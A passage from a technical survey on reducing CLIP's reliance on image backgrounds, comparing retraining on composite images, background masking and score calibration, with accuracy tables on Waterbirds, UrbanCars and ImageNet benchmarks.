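They tested it on a version of Waterbirds whose training images always show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, training only a final layer on top of each model. CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 24.5% to 91.8%. In a control, ordinary training with labels on the same composites reached 71.4%, so about 47 of the 67 points came from the composites and about 20 from the new training objective.

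The method also helped on real photographs. In one test, every training photograph of a car showed grass and every training photograph of a truck showed water. Accuracy on the worst combination of vehicle and background was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP. The retraining had included other vehicles but no trucks, so the benefit extends at least to similar objects. On Waterbirds, fifty outlined objects were enough to come within 3 points of the full result. However, the method makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds, so it is unsuitable for tasks that involve naming the scene.

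### Cutting out the object before classifying

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and hide the background from it, as Rubinstein and colleagues did in their grey-background test on CounterAnimal. Their segmentation program cuts out several regions, so the method needs a rule for deciding which one is the object. In that test, they chose the region that best matched the correct label, which requires knowing the label in advance. They also tried choosing the region for which five CLIP models' predictions were most certain on average, which doesn't require the label. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 in per cent. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of cars in urban and rural scenes, the figures are for the worst combination.

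| Test set | No masking | Chosen without the label | Chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-D, varied backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

Only the middle column shows results that a user could get in practice. In that column, masking greatly improves accuracy when CLIP does badly on the whole picture, but lowers it on ImageNet-9, where CLIP was already right 92% of the time and choosing the wrong region causes more errors than the background did.

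The last column probably overstates how well perfect object selection would work. A picture with ten regions gives CLIP ten chances to produce the right label, and the rule always takes the most favourable result. In a separate test, the two rules were almost equally good at telling objects from backgrounds, which suggests that some of the difference between the columns comes from these extra chances. Masking also takes more computing, since a program has to segment each picture and then run the classifier on every region, five times for the rule that doesn't need the label.

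### Correcting CLIP's scores

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* avoids choosing a single region. Its method works on the numbers CLIP has already computed for each patch of the picture. Patches that match none of the possible labels count mostly as background, and a weighted average of them gives an estimate of what CLIP would compute for the background alone. The method then corrects the score of each label:

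corrected score = score of the picture − λ × score of the estimated background

Suppose an image of a landbird over water scores 0.27 for "waterbird" and 0.25 for "landbird", and its background alone scores 0.22 and 0.17. Subtracting the background scores multiplied by λ = 0.5 gives 0.160 and 0.165, so the prediction changes to "landbird". The method also mixes its estimate of the object with a range of other scenes, applies the same correction to each mixture, and combines the results with the corrected score.

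On Waterbirds, the method raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 77.2% to between 85.4% and 89.5%, with no retraining and almost no extra computation. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 50.9% to between 67.1% and 82.7%. The gains depend on whether the other scenes come from a separate collection of photographs, the other test images, or written descriptions. The source that gave the highest average accuracy also gave the smallest improvement on the worst combination.

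The UrbanCars results show again why the gap alone is a poor guide. TBD, an earlier method, also alters CLIP's representation of the picture.

| Method | Usual scene | Unusual background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| TBD | 58.0 | 50.8 | 7.2 |
| Corrected scores, written descriptions | 89.6 | 48.0 | 41.6 |

TBD nearly closes the gap, but 24.0 of the 37.6 points it removes come from lower accuracy in usual scenes. The corrected scores are better than CLIP's in both columns but leave most of the gap. The correction is the better choice for a user who expects mainly usual scenes. TBD would be better only if nearly all the pictures had unusual backgrounds, and even then by less than 3 points.
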